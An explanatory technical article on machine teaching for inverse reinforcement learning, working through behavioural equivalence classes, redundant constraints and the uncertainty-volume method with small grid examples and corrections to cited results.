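# Optimal teaching for inverse reinforcement learning in a single environment: how a teacher should choose demonstrations

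## The teaching problem: showing a learner what to value

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what an agent values from how it behaves. A learner watches someone drive a car or cross a map, assumes that the behaviour is the best possible under some reward function, and estimates that function, which assigns a number to every situation. In optimal teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward function chooses which behaviour to show so that the learner recovers a suitable reward function from as few demonstrations as possible. This is a problem in machine teaching, the study of how to choose training data when the teacher already knows what the training should produce.

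Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied this question for tasks made up of a series of decisions; earlier theory of teaching had dealt only with classification. Their first example is a small road map on which the teacher wants an agent to reach a target while preferring roads through green areas. A demonstration follows the teacher's preferred route from A, B or C. The route from A takes the green road, which shows the learner the preference. The route from B reveals nothing, and the route from C reveals only a preference about the length of roads. All three demonstrations are correct, but a learner that saw only the routes from B and C, even a hundred times each, would learn nothing about the preference for green areas.

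### Environments, rewards and feature counts

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward function R assigns a number to each state.

*Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) uses an example with five states and two actions, small enough to work out by hand. The last column of the table assumes γ = 0.9.

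| State | Reward | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | Best achievable return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

In states 3, 4 and 5 the agent stays put whatever it does, so its choices matter only in states 1 and 2. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its discounted return is the sum of the rewards it collects, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. An agent in state 5 collects a reward of 2 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted return is 2 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + ... = 20.

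The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return from taking that action once in state s and following the policy afterwards. In state 1, action a has a Q-value of 16.2, because it leads to the reward of 20 in state 5 after two steps, discounted to 0.81 × 20. Action b has a Q-value of 9, because it leads to the reward of 10 in state 3 after one step. The optimal policy therefore takes a in state 1 and b in state 2. If γ were below 0.5, the optimal policy would take b in state 1 to reach the smaller but nearer reward.

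Specifying a separate reward for every state becomes unmanageable in a larger environment. Researchers usually describe each state by a vector of features φ(s) and write the reward as a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is a vector of weights. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) argue that this linear form loses little generality, since the features can be nonlinear functions of the state. Their argument is fair, but the linear form shifts the difficulty to choosing the features.

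Suppose that state 3 has the feature "silver", state 5 has the feature "gold", and the other states have neither. The teacher's true weights are then w* = (1, 2), with silver first. Feature counts, written μ, are the expected discounted sums of the features that an agent meets. Starting in state 1 with action a and acting optimally from then on gives μ = (0, 8.1), because the agent meets no silver and meets gold from the second step onwards. Starting with action b gives μ = (9, 0). Multiplying by the weights gives the Q-values found above, 2 × 8.1 = 16.2 and 1 × 9 = 9. For a fixed policy, feature counts depend on the environment and not on the weights, so they can be computed once and used to score that policy under any weights.

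### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

IRL starts from a policy, or samples of it, and looks for reward weights that would make that policy optimal. A large set of reward functions fits the same observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) call this degeneracy and name it as a key issue for all their methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

In the five-state example, the optimal policy stays optimal if both weights double, if gold is worth 50 and silver 1, or if gold is worth 1 and silver is a penalty of 3. It is optimal for any weights where gold is not negative and is worth at least 1.11 times as much as silver (the ratio of 9 to 8.1). Researchers call the set of all weights that make a policy optimal its behavioural equivalence class. Ambiguity also arises when the reward for each state can be chosen freely. Two rewards can then differ by what Lopes and Melo call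 a potential function, whose contributions cancel along any path so that the ranking of policies stays the same.

The extreme case is a constant reward. If every state gives a reward of 1, every policy in the example has a return of 10, so every policy is optimal. A learner could therefore explain any amount of optimal behaviour by supposing that the teacher does not care about anything. This argument does not hold in every setting. In one of Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches a particular cell, so a positive constant makes it best never to finish and a negative one makes it best to finish quickly. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) add that a constant reward cannot explain every behaviour of a maximum-entropy agent, which trades reward against keeping its actions random. They object to the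 habit of concluding from the constant reward that no environment ever identifies a reward. The constant reward remains a problem for Cakmak and Lopes's learner, which assumes a teacher that simply maximises return.

An IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell suggest choosing one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. Lopes and Melo's learner requires each demonstrated action to beat the alternatives by a small margin, then maximizes the values of all states. Different rules can produce different rewards from the same demonstrations, so a teacher has to account for the learner's rule.

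### The formal problem

Brown and Niekum state the teacher's task as a constrained optimisation. Given an environment and the true weights w*, find the set of demonstrations D that solves:

minimise cost(D)

subject to w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) ≤ ε

with ŵ = IRL(D).

Here π* is the teacher's optimal policy, ŵ is the weight vector the learner infers from D, and π̂ is the optimal policy for ŵ. Each μ is a policy's vector of feature counts, averaged over possible starting states. The left side of the constraint is the policy loss, which is the return, measured by the teacher's reward, that the learner gives up by following π̂ instead of π*. Setting ε to 0 requires exact teaching, and a larger ε allows some loss.

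A learner that starts in state 1 and has concluded that silver and gold are both worth 2 prefers action b, since 2 × 9 is more than 2 × 8.1. Under the true reward, it earns 9 while the teacher earns 16.2, so its policy loss is 7.2. A learner with weights of (1, 50) has a far less accurate estimate of gold's value, but its policy loss is zero.

Because of that contrast, the constraint uses policy loss rather than the distance between ŵ and w*. No demonstration can distinguish w* from 2w*, so a teacher required to convey the true weights would have a problem with no solution. Conveying them would also bring no benefit in the environment where the teaching takes place, because an equivalent reward produces equally good behaviour there. In a different environment, the learner that thinks silver is a penalty could do badly. Lopes and Melo state the same goal slightly more strictly, requiring the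 learner's reward and the teacher's to have the same optimal policy.

The constraint alone still allows a learner to settle on a constant reward. Brown and Niekum therefore assume that the IRL algorithm never returns such a reward when a more informative one fits the demonstrations, and they say that all standard methods meet this condition.

The cost of D depends on whether we count state-action pairs or whole trajectories. In the five-state example, the shortest demonstration has two pairs, action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. A single trajectory that starts in state 1 includes both, so the cost in trajectories is one. A trajectory that starts in state 2 is also optimal but omits the first pair. Lopes and Melo show that their learner, given only the second pair, infers that all states are equally good except state 4, which is very slightly worse. It therefore has no preference between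 the actions in state 1, and if it chooses between them with equal probability, it loses 3.6 on average. Brown and Niekum note that the same framework allows other costs, for instance when some demonstrations are dangerous for the teacher to perform.

The last line of the problem, ŵ = IRL(D), makes the teacher's choice depend on the learner's algorithm. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate this with a straight line through the origin. One example on the line is enough to teach a learner that uses ordinary least squares. The same example fails with ridge regression, which shrinks its estimate towards zero, so the teacher must place the example far enough off the line to offset the shrinkage exactly.

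Exhaustive search is infeasible because the teacher would have to consider every subset D of the available demonstrations. A nine-by-nine grid with one trajectory from each cell gives 2^81 subsets, or about 2.4 × 10^24. For each subset, the teacher would have to run an IRL algorithm and compute the resulting policy. Practical methods instead build D greedily, adding the demonstration that helps most at each step.

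### Who chooses the examples

Most IRL methods treat demonstrations as independent samples of the expert's behavior, which begin wherever the task starts and which the learner does not choose. In active learning, the learner chooses what to ask the expert. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that selects the scenarios in which a person should demonstrate, to save human effort. Most earlier methods asked for one action in one state at a time. The learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) goes further and picks the dynamics under which the expert performs the task. In teaching, the demonstrations are chosen by the teacher, who already knows the reward.

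Zhu and colleagues show how much this can matter with a task far simpler than IRL. A learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, using examples labelled as below or above it.

- With examples drawn at random, the gap around the threshold shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, and the learner needs about 1,000.
- An active learner can halve the remaining interval with each question and needs about 10.
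- A teacher needs two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above, and would still need only two if the required precision were a million times finer.

An active learner uses questions to find the interesting region, which the teacher already knows. Gaps of this size are not guaranteed in a decision task, where one trajectory can provide several pieces of evidence at once and the environment limits which comparisons a teacher can show. The best possible teacher still never needs more demonstrations than an active learner of the same kind, because the teacher could always show exactly the demonstrations the learner would have requested.

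### What the answer is good for

Zhu and colleagues argue that many teachers cannot simply give the learner the reward function, even if they know it. A geologist who can classify rocks cannot transfer the decision rule into a student's head, so they pick instructive samples instead. Other people know exactly what behaviour they want but cannot write it as numbers. This second case is the usual motive for IRL, but it is awkward for the formal problem, because the teaching algorithm needs the reward weights w* as an input and these people cannot state them.

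Researchers have mostly found uses that avoid this problem. Brown and Niekum use the size of the smallest teaching set to measure how hard a task is to teach, which lets researchers compare IRL test problems. The same number is a benchmark for active learners, since none of them can beat it, though a greedy method may return a larger set, whose size is not a strict bound. In both cases the researcher built the task and so knows its reward.

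Cakmak and Lopes also asked people to pick the most informative demonstrations for simple navigation tasks. Only 5 of the 40 people who received no advice on how to choose found an optimal set. Patterns in computed solutions can be turned into advice for human teachers, even when nobody can write down the reward for the task they will eventually teach. The roles can also be reversed. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a robot with a known reward function demonstrates its policy so that people can predict what it will do.

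### Standing assumptions

The basic form of the problem assumes that teacher and learner share the same features and that both know how actions change the state. It also assumes that the teacher demonstrates without mistakes and knows how the learner draws its inferences. Lopes and Melo point out that the earlier methods also require the learner to already know the teacher's policy, or be able to sample from it. The learner needs this to turn a demonstrated action into a constraint on the weights, because the feature counts depend on what the teacher would do next. The basic problem also limits teaching to demonstrations in one environment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) find this restriction throughout the earlier work on teaching IRL learners.

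## How one demonstration rules out reward functions

In the five-state example, the teacher's policy is optimal only if gold is worth at least 1.11 times as much as silver. A single demonstration of action a in state 1 sets this limit and rules out every reward function that violates it.

### From an action to an inequality

Any demonstrated action sets a limit of this kind. Suppose the teacher shows action a in state s. A learner that trusts the teacher to be optimal can infer that

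Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every other action b.

With a linear reward, each Q-value is the weights multiplied by a vector of feature counts, so the inference becomes

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, b) stands for the feature counts from taking b once and then following the teacher's policy. The difference in brackets is a fixed vector, and only w is unknown. The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, so researchers call the inequality a half-space constraint.

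The second line adds the assumption that the agent follows the teacher's policy after its first action. Suppose silver is worth −1 and gold −2. Action a is then the best choice in state 1, because the agent can go on to state 4 and collect nothing. The half-space constraint still excludes these weights, because under the teacher's policy the agent would continue to the gold, for a return of −16.2 against −9 for the silver. Brown and Niekum write the two lines as equivalent, but they are exactly equivalent only for weights that make the teacher's whole policy optimal. This does not hurt the teacher, because any weights that the constraint excludes too early would fail to make the teacher's policy optimal in some other state.

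A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. To find all the weights that make a policy π optimal, it is therefore enough to write one inequality for each state s, each optimal action a and each alternative b:

BEC(π) = {w : w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for all such s, a and b}.

This set is the policy's behavioural equivalence class, or BEC. Ng and Russell derived it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For a reward vector R that lists a separate number for every state, their condition is

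(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix and T_π and T_a hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that the policy lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to. The same set has other names in the literature. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call it the consistent reward set, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, call it the feasible set.

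A set of demonstrations D also has a BEC, which uses only the inequalities for the state-action pairs in D. An error-free teacher shows only optimal pairs, so these inequalities are a subset of the policy's. Any weights that satisfy all of the policy's inequalities also satisfy this subset, so the BEC of D always contains the BEC of the policy. A new demonstration either shrinks the BEC of D or leaves it unchanged. The teacher wants a small D whose BEC equals the policy's.

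### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum work through an example with two rows of three cells. The arrows show the teacher's policy.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | white, episode ends | grey ← | white ↓ |
| Bottom | white ↑ | white ← | white ← |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move off the grid leaves it where it is. Each white cell gives a reward of w0 and the grey cell gives w1. The discount factor is 0.9.

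From the top right cell, the agent could reach the end in two moves by crossing the grey cell. The teacher goes down and around instead, which takes four moves. If the detour is optimal, then

w0 + γw0 + γ²w0 + γ³w0 + γ⁴w0 ≥ w0 + γw1 + γ²w0.

Subtracting w0 and γ²w0 from both sides and dividing by γ leaves

(1 + γ² + γ³)w0 ≥ w1.

With γ = 0.9, the bracket is 1 + 0.81 + 0.729, so w1 ≤ 2.539w0.

The teacher could also have pushed against the wall once before taking the detour. That would have a value of w0 + 0.9 × 4.0951w0, or 4.6856w0, while the detour alone has a value of 4.0951w0. The detour alone is at least as good only if w0 ≤ 0, so the reward for white cells must be zero or negative.

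The constraints w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0 define the BEC of the whole policy. Both come from the first step of the demonstration, so in this grid a learner who sees only the pair "top right cell, down" can infer as much about the reward as one who sees the whole policy.

Demonstrations from other cells rule out fewer reward functions. Only the direction of w affects behaviour, so the table shows the remaining reward functions as a wedge of directions in the plane of w0 and w1. Cakmak and Lopes's method similarly measures ambiguity as a volume.

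| Starting cell | What the demonstration establishes | Remaining wedge | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | w0 ≤ 0 | 180° | 50% |
| Grey | w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ 0.1w0 | 84.3° | 23.4% |
| Bottom middle or bottom right | w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ w0 | 45° | 12.5% |
| Top right | w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ 2.539w0 | 21.5° | 6.0% |

Brown and Niekum use the route along the bottom row as their example of a poor demonstration. It is compatible with weights of (−1, −2), and even with white and grey being equally bad. A learner with either set of weights would cut through the grey cell if it started from the top right.

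### Where the informative states are

The demonstrations in the table differ in what the teacher gave up. From the bottom middle cell, the routes through and around grey are equally long, so avoiding grey shows only that it is no better than white. From the top right cell, the teacher makes two extra moves to avoid grey, so grey must be at least bad enough to justify those moves. Demonstrations are informative when they pass through states where the teacher rejected an alternative that looked good in other respects.

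"Good" here means good under rewards that the learner still considers possible. If the true weights are (−1, −10), the shortcut returns −10.81 and the detour −4.10, so the shortcut is much worse by the teacher's own standard. If grey were worth −3 instead, the shortcut would return −4.51 and the choice would be close. The teacher takes the detour in both cases and the learner infers the same inequality, so the demonstration does not show whether the decision was close.

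A large gap in value is therefore a poor guide to which states a teacher should show. Brown and colleagues found evidence for this in a related problem, where a person checks a robot's values by asking what it would do in selected states. One rule they tried selects "critical states", where the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold. On random grids, this rule produced more questions as the grid grew, even when the number of features stayed fixed. Many of the selected states mattered for the same reason, so asking about all of them was redundant.

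### Redundant constraints

The six-cell policy produces 15 inequalities, because the agent acts in five cells and rejects three actions in each. Twelve of them reduce to w0 ≤ 0. The other three are w1 ≤ 0.1w0, w1 ≤ w0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0. Since w0 cannot be positive, any weights that satisfy the last inequality also satisfy the other two. A constraint is redundant if removing it leaves the BEC unchanged, and 13 of the 15 are redundant.

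In two dimensions a drawing is enough to find them. With more features, Brown and Niekum use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. To test the constraint w·d ≥ 0, where d is a difference in feature counts, the procedure has three steps:

1. Remove the constraint from the list.
2. Find the smallest value of w·d that the remaining constraints allow.
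3. Discard the constraint if that value is still at least 0, and otherwise put it back.

In the grid, the constraint w0 − w1 ≥ 0 is redundant because the remaining constraints already force w0 − w1 to be at least −1.539w0, which cannot be negative. The test must keep 2.539w0 − w1 ≥ 0, however, because removing it would allow the weights (−1, −1), for which 2.539w0 − w1 equals −1.539.

A single pass through the list is enough if the procedure deletes each redundant constraint as soon as it finds one. Two identical constraints make each other redundant, so a procedure that tested both against the full list before deleting anything would delete both. Brown and Niekum also scale every vector to the same length beforehand so that they can remove duplicates with little computation.

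Removing redundant constraints greatly reduces the number of demonstrations chosen. Brown and Niekum ran their set-cover algorithm, which adds demonstrations until they account for every listed constraint, on random grids with 81 cells and eight features. It chose an average of 66.7 state-action pairs with redundant constraints left in and 17.2 with them removed. The average policy loss was 0.001 in both cases, so the extra 49 or so demonstrations did not improve the learner's policy.

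### Does every reward in the class teach the task?

Brown and Niekum's first proposition is that any weights in the BEC of the teacher's policy give zero policy loss, as long as the resulting reward is not constant. If so, a teacher can aim for the BEC without considering the loss separately. The claim holds inside the BEC but can fail on its boundary.

Suppose the true weights are (−1, −10) and the learner settles on (−1, −2.539). The learned reward is not constant, and it satisfies both constraints. But from the top right cell it gives the detour and the shortcut the same return, −4.10, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. If it takes the shortcut, its true return is −10.81, which is 6.71 worse than the teacher's. Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy gives tied actions equal probability, and under that rule the learner still loses 3.36 on average from this cell.

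The other edge of the wedge, with weights of (0, −1), causes a different failure. Under these weights, white cells give a reward of 0, so an agent that wanders among them forever does as well as one that finishes. Under the true reward, that agent receives −1 at every step, for a return of −10, while the teacher's return from the bottom left cell is −1.9.

The argument has a gap because of how the BEC is defined. If w is in the BEC, the teacher's policy is one of the optimal policies for w, but the loss depends on which optimal policy the learner picks. Brown and colleagues later made this point themselves, describing membership in the BEC as necessary but not sufficient for alignment.

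A learner may land exactly on an edge of the BEC because many IRL algorithms solve an optimisation problem, and the solutions to such problems often lie on edges. A learner that drew its weights at random from the BEC would almost never do so. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's linear program, which maximises the gap in value between the teacher's action and the next best action, summed over all states. The program also limits the size of the reward and includes a penalty that favours small rewards.

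For the six-cell grid with one weight per colour, both weights between −1 and 1, and the penalty set to zero, the program's solution is (−0.394, −1), which is the tied reward up to scale. Lowering the reward for white cells closes the gap in the top right cell but widens the gaps in the other four cells by more in total. The solution therefore has no gap in the one cell that matters most for teaching.

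An extra condition repairs the proposition. Besides belonging to the BEC, the learned weights must make every action that is suboptimal under the true reward strictly worse than the teacher's:

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0 whenever a is optimal under w* and b is not.

Because w is in the BEC, the teacher's policy is optimal for w, so the feature counts in the inequality give the best achievable Q-values under w. The inequality is strict, so any action the teacher would reject is suboptimal under w. Every policy that is optimal for w is therefore also optimal for w*, and the loss is zero however the learner breaks ties. The true weights always meet the condition, so the set of weights that meet it is never empty. In the grid, the condition removes the two edges of the wedge and keeps everything between them.

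Brown and colleagues state a version of this result that uses only the strict inequalities. These are enough when the teacher has a single best action in every state, but they can fail when the teacher is indifferent somewhere. Suppose an agent can either take a prize worth 2 or enter a room and take one of two prizes worth 1 each. There is no discounting, and the teacher's policy chooses between the two smaller prizes at random. A learner that values the first prize at 2 and the other two at 2.5 and 1 satisfies the strict inequality, because 2 is more than their average of 1.75. But it will enter the room to get the prize it values at 2.5, and lose 1 by the teacher's standard. The BEC excludes this learner's reward function because it requires the two smaller prizes to have equal value.

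An optimal action is only known to be at least as good as the alternatives, so the learner's algorithm has to add any strict inequality. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward, and uses a strict inequality for every action the teacher did not show. This is risky for an IRL learner because, if the teacher had two equally good actions and showed only one, the strict inequality would exclude the true weights.

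Komanduru and Honorio's algorithm rules out ties by looking for the smallest reward that gives the teacher's action an advantage of at least 1 in every state. In the six-cell grid, this yields weights of about (−1.52, −4.87), which make grey 3.2 times as bad as white. No such reward exists for some policies, which are optimal only with ties. When the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, a small error can reverse a narrow advantage. The number of samples in Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee grows in proportion to 1/β², where β is the smallest advantage that a reward of fixed size can ensure, so halving β quadruples the data required.

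## Choosing demonstrations that shrink the volume of possible rewards

Every half-space constraint excludes some reward weights, so a teacher can compare demonstrations by how many weights each one excludes. Cakmak and Lopes used this idea in the first algorithm for teaching IRL learners. Brown and Niekum later named the algorithm Uncertainty Volume Minimization (UVM), or the volume method for short.

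### Measuring what remains

The weights that satisfy a set of half-space constraints form a cone that extends to infinity, so its volume is infinite too. Cakmak and Lopes therefore require every weight to lie between −M and M, which confines w to a hypercube (a square when there are two features). They measure the learner's uncertainty as the share of the hypercube that satisfies all the constraints from the demonstrations D. To estimate this share, the algorithm draws N weight vectors uniformly at random from the hypercube and counts the survivors:

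V(D) = (number of sampled vectors in the BEC of D) / N.

In the six-cell grid, the demonstration from the top right cell leaves 4.9% of the square, so about 492 of 10,000 sampled vectors would remain.

Because every boundary passes through the origin, these shares don't depend on M, but they do depend on the shape of the bounded region. In 2026, Larian and colleagues still measured reward ambiguity by volume, but they used a ball instead of a hypercube. The top right demonstration leaves 6.0% of a disc but 4.9% of a square, because the square has extra area in its corners and the surviving wedge lies away from them. With only two features, Larian and colleagues could test a dense grid of points covering the whole disc.

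### Picking one demonstration at a time

If the teacher's policy is deterministic, each start state produces one trajectory in a deterministic environment, and the volume method works as follows:

1. Compute the optimal policy from the true weights.
2. Follow the policy from each possible start state for a fixed number of steps, and work out the constraints that each trajectory would add.
3. For each trajectory, count the sampled weight vectors that would survive if the teacher showed it next.
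4. Show the trajectory that leaves the fewest survivors, then return to step 3. Stop when V(D) falls below a threshold that the user has set.

In the six-cell grid, the algorithm picks the top right cell first.

A stochastic policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions, so the same start state can lead to many trajectories. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm first picks the start state whose trajectories leave the fewest weights on average, then generates K trajectories from that state and shows the most informative one. This can miss the best demonstration. Suppose one start state has two equally likely trajectories, which would leave 10% and 50% of the weights, and another has a single trajectory that would leave 25%. The algorithm picks the second state, because 25% is less than the first state's average of 30%, and never shows the trajectory that would have left 10%.

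### Why the greedy choice works

Let F(D) = 1 − V(D) be the share of weights that the demonstrations have removed. Two properties of F explain why picking one demonstration at a time works reasonably well.

F is monotone, which means that adding demonstrations never reduces it: if A is a subset of B, then F(A) ≤ F(B). F is also submodular, which means that a demonstration τ adds less, or at best the same amount, when the learner has already seen more:

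F(A ∪ {τ}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {τ}) − F(B) whenever A is a subset of B.

Both properties hold because each demonstration excludes a fixed set of weights, and earlier demonstrations only affect how much of that set is left to exclude. In the six-cell grid, the route from the bottom middle cell removes 87.5% of the square if the teacher shows it first. It removes only 37.5% if the learner has already seen the bottom left cell, and nothing if the learner has seen the route from the top right.

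These properties limit how far the greedy choice can fall behind. Suppose the best k demonstrations together remove a share R, and the greedy picks so far have removed a share F. Adding all k of the best demonstrations would bring the total to at least R, so at least one of them must remove a further (R − F)/k. The next greedy pick removes at least as much, so it closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × R, which is never more than R/e. The greedy set therefore satisfies

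F(greedy set of size k) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × F(best set of size k),

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.632.

Cakmak and Lopes state this bound for G(D) = −V(D), the quantity their algorithm maximises, but it cannot hold for G because G is negative. If the best set of demonstrations left 10% of the weights, its G would be −0.1, and the bound would require the greedy set's G to be at least −0.063. The greedy set would then leave at most 6.3% of the weights, which is impossible because no set of the same size can leave less than 10%. Their argument is sound for the removed volume, 1 + G. They sketch the proof only for deterministic policies, and note that a stochastic teacher may not find the best demonstration at each step.

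Even the corrected bound allows ten greedy picks to leave almost 37% of the weights when the best ten demonstrations would leave 0.1%. The greedy choice is optimal for a single demonstration, and two greedy picks remove at least 75% of what the best pair could. The bound also compares sets of equal size, whereas the algorithm runs until it reaches a threshold, so the bound does not guarantee that the algorithm uses at most a fixed multiple of the fewest demonstrations needed to reach it.

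### Results on two maps

Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on two small maps with two tasks each. Each open square has exactly one of three features. On the first map, the agent has to cross light and dark grey terrain to reach a star in one corner. On the second, it can finish at either a star or a diamond, which are in different corners.

| Task | Teacher's preference | Where the chosen demonstrations start | Weights left |
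|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both terrains cost the same | The farthest square with two equally long routes | 16% |
| 2 | Dark grey costs more | Where the cost of dark terrain balances the length of the light route | 0.06% |
| 3 | Star and diamond are worth the same | Around the midpoint between them | 3.5% |
| 4 | The diamond is worth more | Around the point where the two goals balance | 2.7% |

Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm chose one demonstration for each task on the first map and two for each task on the second. All the start points lie between options of similar value. In Task 2, the demonstration shows that dark terrain is bad enough to justify a long detour. The start point from Task 1 would be less useful for Task 2, because the learner could assume that both terrains have the same reward and still explain the route. In Task 3, a single route to the star could come from a teacher who wants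 to avoid the diamond, so the learner needs to see a route to each.

In Task 4, the point where the goals are equally attractive should be nearer the star, because the agent is willing to travel farther for the diamond. Cakmak and Lopes say the point shifts towards the more valuable goal, which looks like a slip.

They compared these choices with demonstrations that also followed the optimal policy and differed only in starting from random states. They measured the remaining volume and, after a gradient-based IRL algorithm had estimated the reward, how often the learner's policy agreed with the teacher's. To reach similar performance, random selection needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on the first two tasks and about 8 times as many on the last two. The teaching algorithm used one demonstration per task on the first map and two on the second, so random selection needed roughly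 16 per task on both maps.

Agreement with the teacher's policy is the more convincing measure, because the algorithm does not optimise it directly. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, since a random start may be right beside a goal. The maps were also designed by hand and have only three features, which makes volume easy to estimate. The results show that the choice of start state matters a great deal, but they are only a weak test of whether volume is the right quantity to minimise.

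### A small volume can still allow a large loss

Brown and Niekum object that a threshold on volume does not guarantee a low policy loss. In the six-cell grid, a learner that has seen only the route from the bottom middle cell may still take the shortcut through grey from the top right. The loss is then 6.71 if the true weights are (−1, −10), but only 0.41 if they are (−1, −3). The remaining volume is 12.5% of the square in either case, so a user cannot tell from it which loss to expect.

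The threshold also needs tuning for each environment, because the algorithm stops before it has taught the task if the threshold is too high and never stops if it is too low. In the six-cell grid, even a demonstration of the whole policy leaves 4.9% of the weights, so the algorithm could never reach a threshold of 4%. On Cakmak and Lopes's maps, the chosen demonstration left more than 250 times as much volume in Task 1 as in Task 2.

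In their experiments, Brown and Niekum dropped the threshold and stopped the algorithm when no demonstration reduced the estimated volume any further. This removes the need to tune the threshold, but makes the stopping point depend on how accurate the estimate is.

### Too few samples in many dimensions

Calculating the volume exactly is rarely feasible. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope*, a 2016 paper on volume algorithms, notes that the exact calculation is #P-hard even for a hypercube cut by a single linear inequality. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The volume is easy to calculate after the teacher's first constraint, because a boundary through the centre of the hypercube removes exactly half of it. Further constraints do not generally have this symmetry.

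Exact volumes are hard to calculate, but that is the weaker part of the objection, since the algorithm only needs estimates good enough to rank demonstrations. The bigger problem is that simple sampling fails too. Suppose a teacher's demonstrations reveal the complete order of the feature weights, from best to worst. With k features there are k! possible orders, all equally likely in a random sample, so on average only 1/k! of the sampled rewards match the revealed order.

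| Features | Share that survives | Expected survivors from a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 166,667 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 0.3 |

With ten features, the demonstrations will usually rule out every sampled weight vector before the teacher has finished. The estimated volume is then zero and no further demonstration can reduce it, so the algorithm stops too early. Even before that, a demonstration can seem useless because the weights it would rule out include none of the sampled vectors. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) notes that, in general, the sample has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to give a reasonable estimate.

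Brown and Niekum saw this effect on six-by-six grids, with a million samples and a deterministic teacher. As they added features, the number of state-action pairs chosen by the volume method levelled off and then fell slightly, while their own set-cover method kept choosing more. With ten or more features, the volume method consistently chose too few demonstrations.

Volume can still be estimated in high dimensions, where the simple sampling that Cakmak and Lopes used fails. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) describes a randomised method, due to Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. It builds a sequence of regions in which neighbouring regions are similar in size, estimates the ratio between each pair, and multiplies the ratios together. A share of 1 in 3,628,800, for instance, is about the same as 22 successive halvings,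 and a ratio of one half is easy to estimate by sampling. Brown and Niekum considered a sampler of this general kind, called hit-and-run, which explores a region by a random walk, but they objected that the walks have to be long and that the region must have some interior.

### When two actions tie

A region can lose its interior when the teacher has two equally good actions in the same state. If the teacher demonstrates both a and b, the learner infers that a is at least as good as b and that b is at least as good as a. The two inequalities together require

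w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) = 0.

If the two actions have different feature counts, the remaining weights lie on a flat slice of the hypercube, which has zero volume no matter how wide it is.

A small example shows how this misleads the algorithm. An agent starts in one of two rooms and makes a single choice, which ends the episode. In room 1 it can take copper, take silver or leave with nothing. In room 2 it can take silver or gold. The teacher values copper and silver at 1 each and gold at 5, and the learner considers weights between −10 and 10.

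The demonstration "gold in room 2" would leave half of the cube. Taking copper in room 1 leaves only three eighths, because it shows that copper is worth at least as much as silver and at least as much as nothing. Taking silver there leaves the same share, so the algorithm starts in room 1 either way. Suppose it shows copper. The possible next steps are:

| Next demonstration | Share of the cube left |
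|---|---|
| Copper in room 1 again | 37.5% |
| Gold in room 2 | 22.9% |
| Silver in room 1 | 0% |

The algorithm shows silver in room 1 and stops, with an estimated uncertainty of zero. The two-stage version for stochastic teachers also returns to room 1. The average of 37.5% and 0% there is 18.75%, which is lower than the 22.9% for room 2.

The learner now knows that copper and silver have the same non-negative value, but it has learned nothing about gold. In three quarters of the remaining slice, gold is worth less than silver. A learner with any of those weights would take silver in room 2 and lose 4. One more demonstration would rule out all those weights, but the algorithm has already stopped.

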